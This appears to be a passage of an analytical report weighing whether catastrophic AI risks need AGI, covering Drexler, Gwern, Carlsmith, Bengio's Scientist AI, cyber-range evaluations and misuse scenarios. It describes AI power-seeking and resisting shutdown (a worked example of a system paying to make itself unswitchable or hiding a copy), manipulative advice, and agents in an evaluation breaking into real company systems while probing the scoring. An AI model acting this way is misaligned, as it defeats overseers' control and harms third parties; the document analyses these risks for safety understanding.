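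He also separates learning from doing. People learn while they work, but a company can train a system, test it and release a version that doesn't change. It can then train the next version on experience gathered from thousands of copies. A fleet of driverless cars can learn from millions of miles a day without any one car rewriting its own software.

This separation leads to his account of how AI could speed up its own development. Many people had imagined a single system that rewrites itself, becomes more capable and rewrites itself again. Drexler reasons as follows:

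1. AI will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks.
2. The tasks in AI research that machines can't yet do are human tasks.
3. So AI will gradually automate and speed up AI research as well.

The improvement happens across a whole industry. One tool searches for better network designs, another tunes the training, and another tests the product, and each makes the next generation of tools better. No system has to modify itself or have any goal beyond its own task. He argues that combining these functions in a single agent would make the engineering harder and bring no obvious benefit.

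The set of services as a whole is then general, because it includes services that develop new ones for new work. Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operating theatres. One service discusses the hospital's needs, others propose designs, build a prototype and look for faults, and another monitors the finished scheduler. The scheduler can only plan operating-theatre schedules, but the same set of services could have developed almost any other product.

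Drexler distinguishes three roles for people. Participation means doing a step in the process, which can delay it. Guidance means setting objectives and judging results, and monitoring means watching for danger. People can guide and monitor basic research without doing any of its steps, so he thinks it could run at machine speed while they still direct it. He limits this claim to basic technology such as training methods. Products that affect the world directly need more human involvement, but consulting people is part of the work of designing an aircraft or a hospital, because only they can say what they want.

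He doesn't think competition will force people to hand over their most important decisions. Missile defence and rapid trading favour automatic control because a slow response can lose everything. Strategy usually allows more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest good options for people to choose from.

To discourage misleading advice, Drexler also proposes that developers score advice by the result it would produce if the client followed it. Suppose an honest plan would produce $100 million of benefit if adopted and has a 50% chance of being adopted, while an exaggerated pitch for a worse plan, worth $80 million, has a 90% chance. If developers score the advice by its expected result, the pitch scores higher, with $72 million against $50 million. Under Drexler's method, the honest plan scores higher because the chance of adoption no longer counts, so manipulation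 adds nothing to the score. That removes one reason for deception, but Drexler acknowledges that companies competing for customers may still prefer advice that sells.

### General learners and open-ended goals

One reply to Drexler is that a single general learning method might beat a large collection of services. Whoever found such a method wouldn't have to wait for an industry to build a service for every task. Language models partly support this reply, because one model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler has since accepted that they weaken his claim that combining so many abilities in one system would be too complicated.

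However, they weaken the case for separate specialised systems more than the case for bounded tasks. A company can give the same general model a translation job and then a scheduling job, with different permissions for each. The developer gets the savings of generality described in the previous section, and the client still gets a service that ends. Drexler's proposal can still work as a way of *using* general models, but the limits are then easier to remove because the capable system already exists.

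A harder objection is that making money, unlike translating a text, has no natural stopping point. A system told to keep increasing a firm's profits would have to find its own tasks, choose among them and keep going, which would make it an agent with an open-ended goal. Drexler himself lists "money-maximizers" as a particularly difficult problem. He also thinks that AGI agents will probably appear unless people prevent them, partly because advanced services would make them easier to build. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* describes his hope that by then other AI services will be strong enough to help people detect and contain a rogue agent.

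An owner could still split the pursuit of profit into bounded jobs, by asking for ten business proposals, approving two and setting a budget for each. This works well if opportunities last for months. If they last for three days and approval takes five, the owner loses all of them to a rival who lets the system decide. Drexler gives reasons to think that only a small part of the economy resembles the three-day case, but he doesn't measure it.

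### Gwern's case for agents

Gwern argues that agents will beat tools because they will be more intelligent and worth more to their users.

The economic argument for letting systems act on their own rests on demand and speed. People ask for advice because they want a result, so a product that delivers the result will usually sell better. Someone who asks for directions, for example, wants to arrive and would rather not drive at all. Human oversight also limits speed. If an overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, removing every other delay only doubles the system's speed. The faster the software gets, the more speed is lost by keeping the overseer.

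Human checks can also become less useful as the software improves. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly selected from the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Overseers may also lose the skills they need to judge a recommendation, much as drivers who always follow satellite navigation do.

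His argument about intelligence is more unusual. He uses "action" for any choice that affects how a system computes or learns, and finds that such choices help at every level:

- **During a computation,** a model can concentrate on the relevant part of an image, spend longer on hard problems or look something up in a database.
- **During training,** a learning system can choose which examples to study and how much to adjust after each one.
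- **In gathering data,** it can ask for the examples it would learn most from. A model that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat needs more cats.
- **In designing the next model,** software can test different structures and settings and keep the ones that work.
- **In the outside world,** it can try something, observe the result and try something better.

Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a part fails above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and engineers want to know that temperature to within one degree. If they test at random temperatures, they need on the order of 1,000 tests. If they always test at the midpoint of the remaining range, they need only ten, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves less than one. For problems of this type, choosing the data this way reduces the number of tests from roughly 1/ε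 to roughly log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error as a fraction of the range.

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, shows the same thing on a large scale. It first learned to predict moves in recorded human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, because it could explore positions that no person had ever reached.

Gwern adds a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do everything a tool can. It therefore performs as well as a tool when acting doesn't help, and better when it does. He notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless.

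The argument about intelligence is persuasive on its own terms, but many of the "actions" it describes have little to do with autonomy. A system that concentrates on part of an image changes nothing outside the computer. AlphaGo's practice games were harmless, and the finished program can show a person its recommended move. So a developer can separate learning from doing, as Drexler describes, by letting a system make millions of choices in training and then selling the result as a tool.

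Choosing data can even reduce the time spent on approval, because fewer tests need approving. If an engineer takes three minutes to approve each of the ten temperature tests, the approvals add half an hour, but the better choice of tests has made about 990 others unnecessary. The conflict between learning and approval is serious only where a system has to try a great many things in the real world. *Tools versus agents* makes a similar distinction between finding a route, for which tools seem very effective, and plans that involve research and experiments, which favour an agent.

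But Gwern has a good answer to Karnofsky's favourite example, Google Maps. The service probably tests changes on its users all the time and keeps those that increase use, and its recommendations alter the traffic that it then measures. Each driver can refuse a route, but the service as a whole still acts on traffic and responds to the results. People can therefore approve every step without anyone controlling the overall effect.

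### What it costs to approve every step

Suppose a job has 20 steps, and a person working alone takes 30 minutes over each. An AI system does the work k times as fast, but somebody must spend r minutes approving each step before the next can begin. Then

speed-up = 30 / (30/k + r)

As the AI gets faster, the first term in the brackets shrinks but r stays the same, so the speed-up can never exceed 30/r.

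| Arrangement | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Instant AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 10 times | 100 times | no limit |
| One 5-minute review for every five steps | 7.5 times | 23 times | 30 times |
| 3 minutes of approval per step | 5 times | 9.1 times | 10 times |
| 3 minutes of approval per step, after a 12-minute wait | 1.7 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

The table supports Gwern's claim that the pressure to remove people from the process grows as AI improves. If a person spends three minutes approving each step, making the AI ten times faster less than doubles the speed of the job, whereas without approval it makes the job ten times faster.

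But these caps are high by economic standards. A person who spends three minutes approving each step can get through 20 steps an hour, compared with two when working alone. That is ten times as much work per hour of human labour, even in the last row, because the approver can work on other jobs during the wait. If the whole economy made this gain over 20 years, output per hour would grow by about 12% a year, well above what the earlier sections called a large gain. Long delays are ruinous in rapid trading or missile defence, but they hardly matter for a contract that the client needs by Friday.

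Approval also reduces the number of undetected errors. Suppose each step of a 20-step job has a 1% chance of a serious error, and the approver catches 80% of these errors. One hour of approval then lowers the expected number of undetected errors from 0.2 per job to 0.04. That hour is worthwhile if the harm from an undetected error is equivalent to losing more than about six hours of the approver's time. The threshold rises to 25 hours if the approver has grown careless and catches only 20% of errors. If the approver still catches 80% but the AI's error rate falls to 0.1% per step, the threshold is more than 60 hours.

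A sensible firm would therefore drop human checks on minor, reversible steps and keep them on others, such as paying a supplier or deleting a database. This would settle much of the dispute over tools versus agents, because the system would act alone most of the time while a person still made the consequential decisions.

### What firms and AI developers report

Agents have spread quickly. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on their earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. Profits may come later, and a yes-or-no question would miss increases at firms that had already seen a gain. Still, these figures are much stronger evidence that firms want agents than that agents have raised profits.

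At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a shrinking share of the changes as AI-assisted output grew. That fits Gwern's prediction that overseers will start approving work without checking it or drop out altogether. It also shows that the cap in the table isn't fixed, since a company under pressure can reduce r by checking less.

AI developers use agents more than almost anyone, but by their own figures, much of their work still needs human direction. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though still under human supervision. The percentages measure different things, and Anthropic used its own models for the second estimate. Even so,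 an AI system can evidently write most of a company's code while people direct most of its research.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. A person also had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents finished successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Anthropic's finding that success falls more slowly with task length in chats, where a person can correct the model, also suggests that human involvement helps with longer tasks.

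For now, human direction doesn't just slow these systems down but seems to make them more useful on long jobs. This may not last, since Anthropic's figure rose by about 25 points in six months and OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

### Why demand for agents doesn't show that the gains need them

Demand for agents doesn't show that AI's economic gains depend on them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, observes that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. That is a good reason to expect agents, but it shows only that buyers prefer them, not how much worse systems that don't act on their own would be.

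Suppose a job costs $100 when a person does it, $12 when a supervised system does it ($2 for computing and $10 for a person to check the work), and $3 when an agent does it alone. Every firm that cares only about cost will buy the agent, so a survey would find overwhelming demand for it. Yet the supervised system saves $88, about 91% of the $97 that the agent saves. If the agent's extra mistakes cost other people $15 per job, society would be better off with the supervised system, but the firm would still choose the agent.

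It is also a mistake to assume that agents never add much. A job worth $5 isn't worth doing if supervision costs $10, but it is worth doing if an agent can do it alone for $3. There may be a vast number of such jobs, such as chasing small unpaid bills or monitoring a minor computer system at night. Any estimate of what people would lose without agents has to include these jobs, along with work that is too fast for a person to check. The RAND comparison described earlier doesn't isolate this loss, because its agents also multiply and can replace every kind of worker.

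The example also shows why agents may spread even if the gains don't depend on them. A firm that charges $12 for something its rivals sell for $4 will lose its customers, even though the $8 difference is small compared with the original $100.

### A general system with no goals of its own

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a design for a system with general abilities but no agency. Today's chatbots learn partly by imitating people and partly by earning their approval. Bengio and colleagues fear that both methods can produce systems with goals of their own, so they would instead train a system to explain what it observes.

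Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could account for the data and assigns each a probability. An inference machine answers questions by combining what the theories imply, weighted by those probabilities:

P(answer) = sum over theories of P(answer if the theory is true) × P(theory, given the data)

Suppose somebody asks whether a new industrial process will cause a dangerous leak. Under one theory, which has a 90% probability of being right, the chance of a leak is 0.1%. Under another, which has a 10% probability, the chance is 20%. The combined chance is about 2.1% (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2). A system that relied only on the more likely theory would answer 0.1%, which understates the risk by a factor of about 20.

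The system would have no lasting goals and take no actions in the world. Researchers could use it to compare hypotheses and choose informative experiments, then run the experiments themselves. This would provide much of the benefit Gwern attributes to choosing one's own data, as the temperature tests did. The approach would work less well when the system has to make thousands of quick attempts and adjust after each one.

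A more basic difficulty is that somebody could deliberately turn the system into an agent, even if the design prevents one from arising by accident. A short program could ask the system which action would best achieve some goal, carry out that action, report what happened and ask again. Karnofsky separates calculating an action from executing it, which makes the second step easy to leave out but also easy to add back.

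The design is also unproven. Bengio and colleagues set out a research programme in 2025 but did not report tests of a finished system. Nobody can list every theory that might explain the world, so a real system would have to approximate the sum over theories, and an approximation can be overconfident about the unfamiliar cases that matter most. Meanwhile, commercial developers have put enormous amounts of money into agents.

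Bengio and colleagues also suggest a use for Scientist AI that fits this market better, as a guardrail for agents that other people build. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action will cause serious harm and block the action if the chance is too high. With a threshold of 1%, it would block the industrial process above. If the check took a second instead of three minutes, the limit on speed would almost disappear. But people would have to define harm in advance and trust the estimates, and the systems doing the work would still be agents.

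## Which disasters require AGI and which do not

Agents that act without supervision matter for safety because the most discussed AI disaster, loss of control, involves them. In that scenario, AI systems pursue goals that people did not choose, and people can no longer stop them. The case for forgoing AGI assumes that this and most other catastrophic dangers would disappear if nobody built AGI.

### The argument for loss of control

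In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith sets out the argument in steps that readers can check. He considers AI systems that meet three conditions. They have advanced capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at some work that brings power, such as hacking, engineering, scientific research or persuasion. They plan, using a model of the world to choose and carry out actions that serve an objective. They also have strategic awareness, meaning their model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining power over people or of being switched off.

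His argument has six steps, all concerning the years up to 2070. The right-hand column lists the properties that each step uses.

| Step | Properties it uses |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems that meet all three conditions. | Capability in a field that brings power, the ability to plan, and wide knowledge of the world |
| 2. Companies and states have strong incentives to build and use them. | Autonomy, because buyers must gain something from systems that plan and act |
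| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that sometimes do but still look attractive to use. | Capability, because people struggle to predict a system that can outthink them |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in harmful ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total. | Autonomy and wide knowledge |
| 5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power. | Very high capability, and probably generality across all the systems involved |
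| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, which drastically worsens humanity's prospects. | None, since this is a judgement about value |

Step 4 follows from simple reasoning about plans. Suppose a system chooses plans only by how much they are expected to earn for a firm over ten years. It earns $10 million a year while running, but there is a 20% chance that the owners will switch it off after two years. Its expected earnings are $84 million (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20). If it could spend $5 million to make itself impossible to switch off, its expected earnings would rise to $95 million, so it would choose that plan even without malice or fear of death. Programmers could add a penalty for tampering with the off switch, but they would also have to foresee other routes to the same result, such as hiding a copy on another computer.

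Carlsmith thinks AI differs from other dangerous technologies because a system that seeks power might try to defeat the people trying to stop it. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist the cleanup. The more capable the AI system, the harder it would be to stop.

Joseph Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% in 2021. He called that estimate highly unstable, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The original estimate included a 65% chance for the first of six steps, that it becomes possible and financially feasible to build advanced AI systems that plan and act strategically. If that happened, the other five steps together had a chance of only about 8% (0.05 ÷ 0.65). By those figures, even somebody certain that such systems were coming should have expected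 people to keep control.

### Whether loss of control needs AGI

Carlsmith deliberately wrote his conditions so that they would not require AGI. A system has to excel only at *some* work that brings power. A system that could break into most computers would meet the capability condition even if it couldn't draft a contract or manage a shop and fell far short of people at most cognitive work.

Strategic awareness is harder for a narrow system to have. AlphaGo plans its moves, but its model of the world contains only a Go board, so it can't represent the consequences of being switched off. Carlsmith thinks the same is true of self-driving cars, whose models cover little beyond roads and traffic. Systems this specialised seem to pose no danger of this kind. Language models are different because training on internet text teaches them about companies, governments and computer networks, even when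 their task doesn't require it. A system can know about many fields but be good at working in only one or two, and the early steps of the argument require little more than that.

A system that only answers questions, with no freedom to act, can still be a planner in Carlsmith's sense if it chooses its answers to bring about some result. Requiring human approval would stop it from taking power openly, but not from giving misleading advice, which is the danger Yudkowsky raised about tools.

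A group of narrow systems can also form a planner. In Carlsmith's example, a company automates its chief executive's job with four programs. One proposes plans, a second predicts their effect on long-term earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and the fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for other software. None of the four pursues earnings by itself, but together they do. Drexler's services could also form a planner if somebody connected them this way. As a safeguard, a person could do one of the four jobs, though this would slow the system down.

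Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* disagrees and lists loss of control among the risks that depend on AGI. The two positions are easier to reconcile at the fifth step than at the earlier ones. An AI system that excelled only at hacking might copy itself widely and do enormous damage. But to keep humanity out of power permanently, it would need machines or people to provide electricity, repairs and new computer chips. It might get people to do this for a while by paying or deceiving them. Holding out for decades against determined opposition seems to require AI systems that can together do most of what an economy needs, even if no single system is AGI.

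A damaging loss of control could happen without AGI, but a permanent one probably needs AGI or a collection of systems that amounts to it.

### Two reasons for scepticism

Some sceptics expect useful AI to stay narrow. In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Wim Naudé (2022) notes that developers build AI systems to maximize some measure of success, much as economists imagine rational consumers do. This works only in what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities can be specified in advance. Narrow AI systems are therefore very smart agents in very simple situations, and Naudé thinks this makes their existential risk minimal. He acknowledges ordinary safety problems but concludes that existential risk from AI is science fiction.

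Naudé's paper appeared in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. His argument still works well for chess engines and protein predictors, but it is much less convincing for a coding agent that searches the internet, runs programs and handles problems nobody listed beforehand.

The expectation behind it is still reasonable, and Carlsmith takes it seriously. He points out that many tasks, such as translation, don't seem to need planning or strategic awareness. He also thinks people have a poor record of predicting that AI will need an ability because humans use it for the same job. He writes that he would find it a substantial source of comfort if planners turned out not to be especially useful. Since then, companies have sold planning agents to many large firms, which makes his second step look stronger than it did in 2021.

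He is himself more sceptical that power-seeking would succeed. People would probably see smaller failures first, such as an AI system stealing money, and could respond with recalls, laws and international agreements. Societies have already held back from human cloning and, in some countries, from nuclear power. This is a good reason to doubt the fifth step, but a weaker one if AI improves faster than governments can respond, or if systems behave well until they can no longer be stopped.

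Other sceptics think AGI itself is a confused idea. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that even people have general intelligence. Carlsmith, who does believe AI is dangerous, complains that the term sometimes means human-level ability, sometimes an ability to learn, and sometimes just "the big AI thing". The criticism is fair, but his argument for the danger never relies on the term. A system that can plan, hack and foresee being switched off is equally dangerous whether or not anyone can define AGI. The confusion is a bigger problem for the claim that the main risk comes from AGI, because without a definition, nobody can say at what point that risk begins.

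### Misuse in biology

In the disasters that people most often describe as possible without AGI, a human intends the harm. For example, someone who wants to cause an epidemic may lack the knowledge, and an AI system could supply some of it or help correct mistakes. The system would need to be very capable in biology, but it would not need broad skills or any autonomy. According to Transformer, a model with powerful biological abilities would be enough for a malicious expert, even if it was poor at everything else.

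Language models score well on written tests of biology, sometimes better than experts. Laboratory work also takes manual skill and judgement that written tests don't measure, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomized trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Over eight weeks, 76 participants worked with ordinary internet resources, and 77 could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. No participant could ask another person for help.

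Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant in the full group. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial is less reassuring than those percentages suggest, because so few people finished. Even a doubling of the completion rate, from five people without AI to ten with it, would not have been significant by the researchers' test. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. The results are consistent with a modest benefit and make a huge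 one unlikely, at least for beginners working alone with those models.

Results from beginners provide little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills the beginners lacked, or about the much stronger models available by the end of 2026. Even a modest benefit could matter if AI also encouraged more people to try. Suppose ten people attempt a catastrophic attack over a decade, each with a 1% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 0.1. If AI triples the number of attempts and raises the chance of success to 1.4%, the expected number rises to 0.42. Both of these effects are invented for illustration, and nobody has good data on how AI changes the number of attempts.

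One reason to doubt this scenario is that, besides knowledge, an attacker needs materials, equipment, time and secrecy, which AI advice doesn't provide. But among the disasters that need no AGI, an epidemic is one of the clearest ways a large part of humanity could be killed, because a disease can keep spreading long after the person who released it has lost control of it.

### Large cyber attacks

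The evidence on hacking is more alarming and much more recent. AI can help attackers find weaknesses in software, and an AI agent can carry out the whole attack. In principle, an AI could cause a disaster this way without being AGI, because it would need to be capable in only one field. Autonomy matters more than it does in biology, because a program that needs no human guidance can attack thousands of targets at once.

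The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an April 2026 test on a 32-step range, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and AISI had told the model to attack and given it access. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

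A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in six of ten attempts. It also finished a range focused on industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment, in three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* places these results in a longer trend. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its earlier estimate of eight months. That means the length grows nearly sixfold each year instead of threefold. The two newest models were above even the faster trend, though AISI had only six tasks long enough to test them properly.

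AISI then built a harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke in every time they completed a run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed and tested their own theories about how the network worked, without human help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful run by the newer model at $168. At that price a thousand runs would cost $168,000, so cost alone would not deter a criminal gang.

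Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network was small and had automatic protection, but it had no security team, real users or cloud services. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But AISI regards its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

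Irregular's earlier outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), supports some of this caution. Irregular judged that attackers using the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Sceptics also point out that an earlier model, GPT-5.5, matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* examines this objection. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers find them, but this advantage depends on defenders getting the best models first. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were closer to the leading models on cyber tasks than in 2025, when they lagged by six to ten months.

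In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR, a non-profit that investigated, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

Nobody had asked for that attack, so it resembles the fourth step of Carlsmith's argument on a small scale. People should still be careful about how much they infer from it. Suppose somebody starts with a 5% belief that AI will cause human extinction. They think an incident like this had a 90% chance of happening if they are right, and a 60% chance even if they are wrong, because new technology often goes badly wrong in less than fatal ways. By Bayes' rule, their belief should rise to about 7%:

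0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 0.07

The incident is weak evidence for the broader claim, because it would be fairly likely whether or not that claim is true. It is much stronger evidence for the narrower claim that developers can't yet reliably contain their agents.

All the systems in AISI's tests and the Hugging Face attack were general-purpose models working as agents. They show that AI can be seriously dangerous before it becomes something everyone would call AGI, but nobody tested specialised systems, so we can't tell from this evidence whether those are dangerous too. A program that could only hack might perform as well as the general-purpose models. However, the Astra models succeeded partly by combining knowledge of cryptography, operating systems and network protocols, and it isn't clear how narrow a system could be and still do that.

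It is also doubtful whether a cyber attack could cause a catastrophe in the sense used here. Attackers could kill many people by blacking out a region or shutting hospitals. But the damage would kill a large part of humanity only if it stayed unrepaired across much of the world for months, despite the efforts of engineers everywhere to restore supplies.

### Errors in military systems

An AI system for military warning needs very little generality to contribute to a disaster. It might only decide whether a pattern of signals means that missiles are coming. It also doesn't need to control weapons, since a false report can lead to disaster if the people who receive it believe it and have only minutes to respond.

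Suppose a warning system wrongly reports an attack once every ten years, and commanders believe 5% of these false alarms. They will act on one about every 200 years. Suppose an AI system that makes a tenth as many errors then replaces it, giving one false alarm a century. If its good record leads commanders to believe half of its false alarms, they will still act on one about every 200 years, so the greater accuracy will not have reduced the risk.

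The best evidence comes from older technology. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. The case shows that a narrow, fairly crude system can bring nuclear war closer, and that a doubtful human can stop the process.

Governments have good reason to keep such people in place. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment wouldn't prevent a misleading report from reaching the human who decides, but it makes a fully automatic war less likely. Separate sources of warning can also expose a false report if they don't all depend on the same software. This danger would exist without AI, and better AI could reduce it if commanders remained suspicious. Nuclear weapons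 would do nearly all the killing, but a large nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity, so the scenario meets the definition of a catastrophe.

### Linked failures in infrastructure and finance

A shared fault can make many companies fail at the same time. Suppose ten electricity companies each have a 1% chance in any year of a serious software failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is one in 100 billion billion. If they all use the same AI system and half of each company's risk comes from a fault in that system, the chance rises to about one in 200.

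Automatic systems can also fail on a large scale without anything like AGI. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour, as trading programs responded to each other's sales. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, not an attack, disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

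Specialised systems could cause failures at many organisations at once, but general ones might make them more likely. Building one model and using it for thousands of tasks saves money, but it also means that thousands of organisations share the model's faults. A bank, a power company and a hospital that once used different software could all fail for the same reason. Autonomy adds to the danger when the systems act too quickly for people to intervene.

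The examples also give reason to doubt how bad the result would be. Share prices recovered the same day in 2010, and technicians repaired most of the affected computers within days or weeks in 2024. Stock exchanges can suspend trading, and power companies can often return to manual control. Linked failures could cause great hardship, particularly during a war or an epidemic, but they seem the least likely of the scenarios here to cause a catastrophe on their own.

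### Concentration of power

A small group of people could use AI to take or keep power over everyone else. Rulers have always needed cooperation from soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

Suppose an illegal seizure of power needs the cooperation of 100 officers, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The chance that nobody stops it is about 0.6%. If machines replace all but five of the officers, the chance rises to about 77%. The machines don't need goals of their own, because the people in charge supply them. The danger comes from obedient AI, so preventing loss of control over AI would not remove it and could make it worse.

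How general an AI rulers need depends on what they want it to do. Narrow software that recognizes faces or reads private messages can already help a government find its opponents. Replacing most of an army, a civil service and a workforce would take systems that together can do almost everything, which is close to AGI.

The evidence for the extreme version is mostly indirect. No government has yet replaced enough people with AI to test it, and the history of coups shows only that it sometimes matters when people refuse to cooperate. Opponents, other states and rival companies would also have AI and could use it to resist, but that protection would be weak if one group gained a large lead in AI. If such a regime could never be removed, most people would permanently lose control over their future, even though a few would keep it.

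### Gradual loss of human influence

Human influence could also decline without anyone seizing it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that small advances in AI could slowly remove people's influence over the economy, culture and government, until people could no longer recover it. They think this could happen without any single transformative advance, as companies and states follow their existing incentives.

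Taxation shows the mechanism most clearly. Suppose workers receive 60% of a country's income, the owners of machines receive 40%, and the government taxes both at the same rate. The government then gets 60% of its revenue from workers, which gives it a strong reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI cuts the workers' share to 10%, the government gets only 10% of its revenue from them, so it would lose much less by neglecting them, even though nobody has decided to do that.

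*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version of this path, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford to live. Because no single system causes the harm, the proposed remedies mainly concern how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, which is sudden and overwhelming, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. These harms are social problems that people usually discuss separately from extinction. A healthy society might survive any one of them, but together they could leave it too weak to withstand a shock that it would once have survived.

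Economic growth models give a reason to expect people to keep some influence for a long time. In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, workers kept a large share of income because a few essential tasks still required them. Full gradual disempowerment therefore seems to require AI that can do nearly all valuable work, though not necessarily in a single system.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that both scenarios assume technological progress will continue, although wars, shortages or public opposition could interrupt it. People would also have decades to notice the change and respond, for instance by taxing machines and sharing the income. But their power to insist on such policies might decline over the same decades. This argument is plausible but has little direct evidence, since no society has yet gone far enough down this path to show whether people could turn back.

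### What remains without AGI

Narrow AI can be dangerous, so "not AGI" does not mean "safe." Transformer compares such AI to a toddler with a gun. But many disasters end with repairs and new rules, so it is also a mistake to treat every AI accident as a sign of approaching extinction.

Suppose somebody puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%, with six percentage points from loss of control over AGI, one from loss of control over lesser systems, and three from all other scenarios. They can truthfully say that AGI is the main danger. But if nobody ever built AGI, a 4% chance of catastrophe would remain, assuming the other risks stayed the same. Those risks might change, because AGI could help people defend against epidemics and cyber attacks as well as cause them.

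These numbers are invented, and the evidence supports only a rough ordering. Permanent loss of control depends most on AGI, or on many systems that together amount to it. The extreme forms of concentrated power and lost influence also depend on very broad automation. Epidemics and nuclear war depend least on AGI, and of the remaining scenarios, they could most directly kill a large part of humanity.

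| Scenario | Generality needed | Autonomy needed | Capability needed | If AGI is never built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of control | High, in one system or many together | High | Above the best humans in fields that bring power | Much less likely |
| Damaging but temporary loss of control | Wide knowledge, but skill in only a few fields | High | High in a field such as hacking | Remains |
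| Misuse in biology | Low | Low: a person does the work | High in biology | Remains |
| Large cyber attack | Low in principle, though the systems tested were general-purpose | High for many attacks at once | High in software | Remains |
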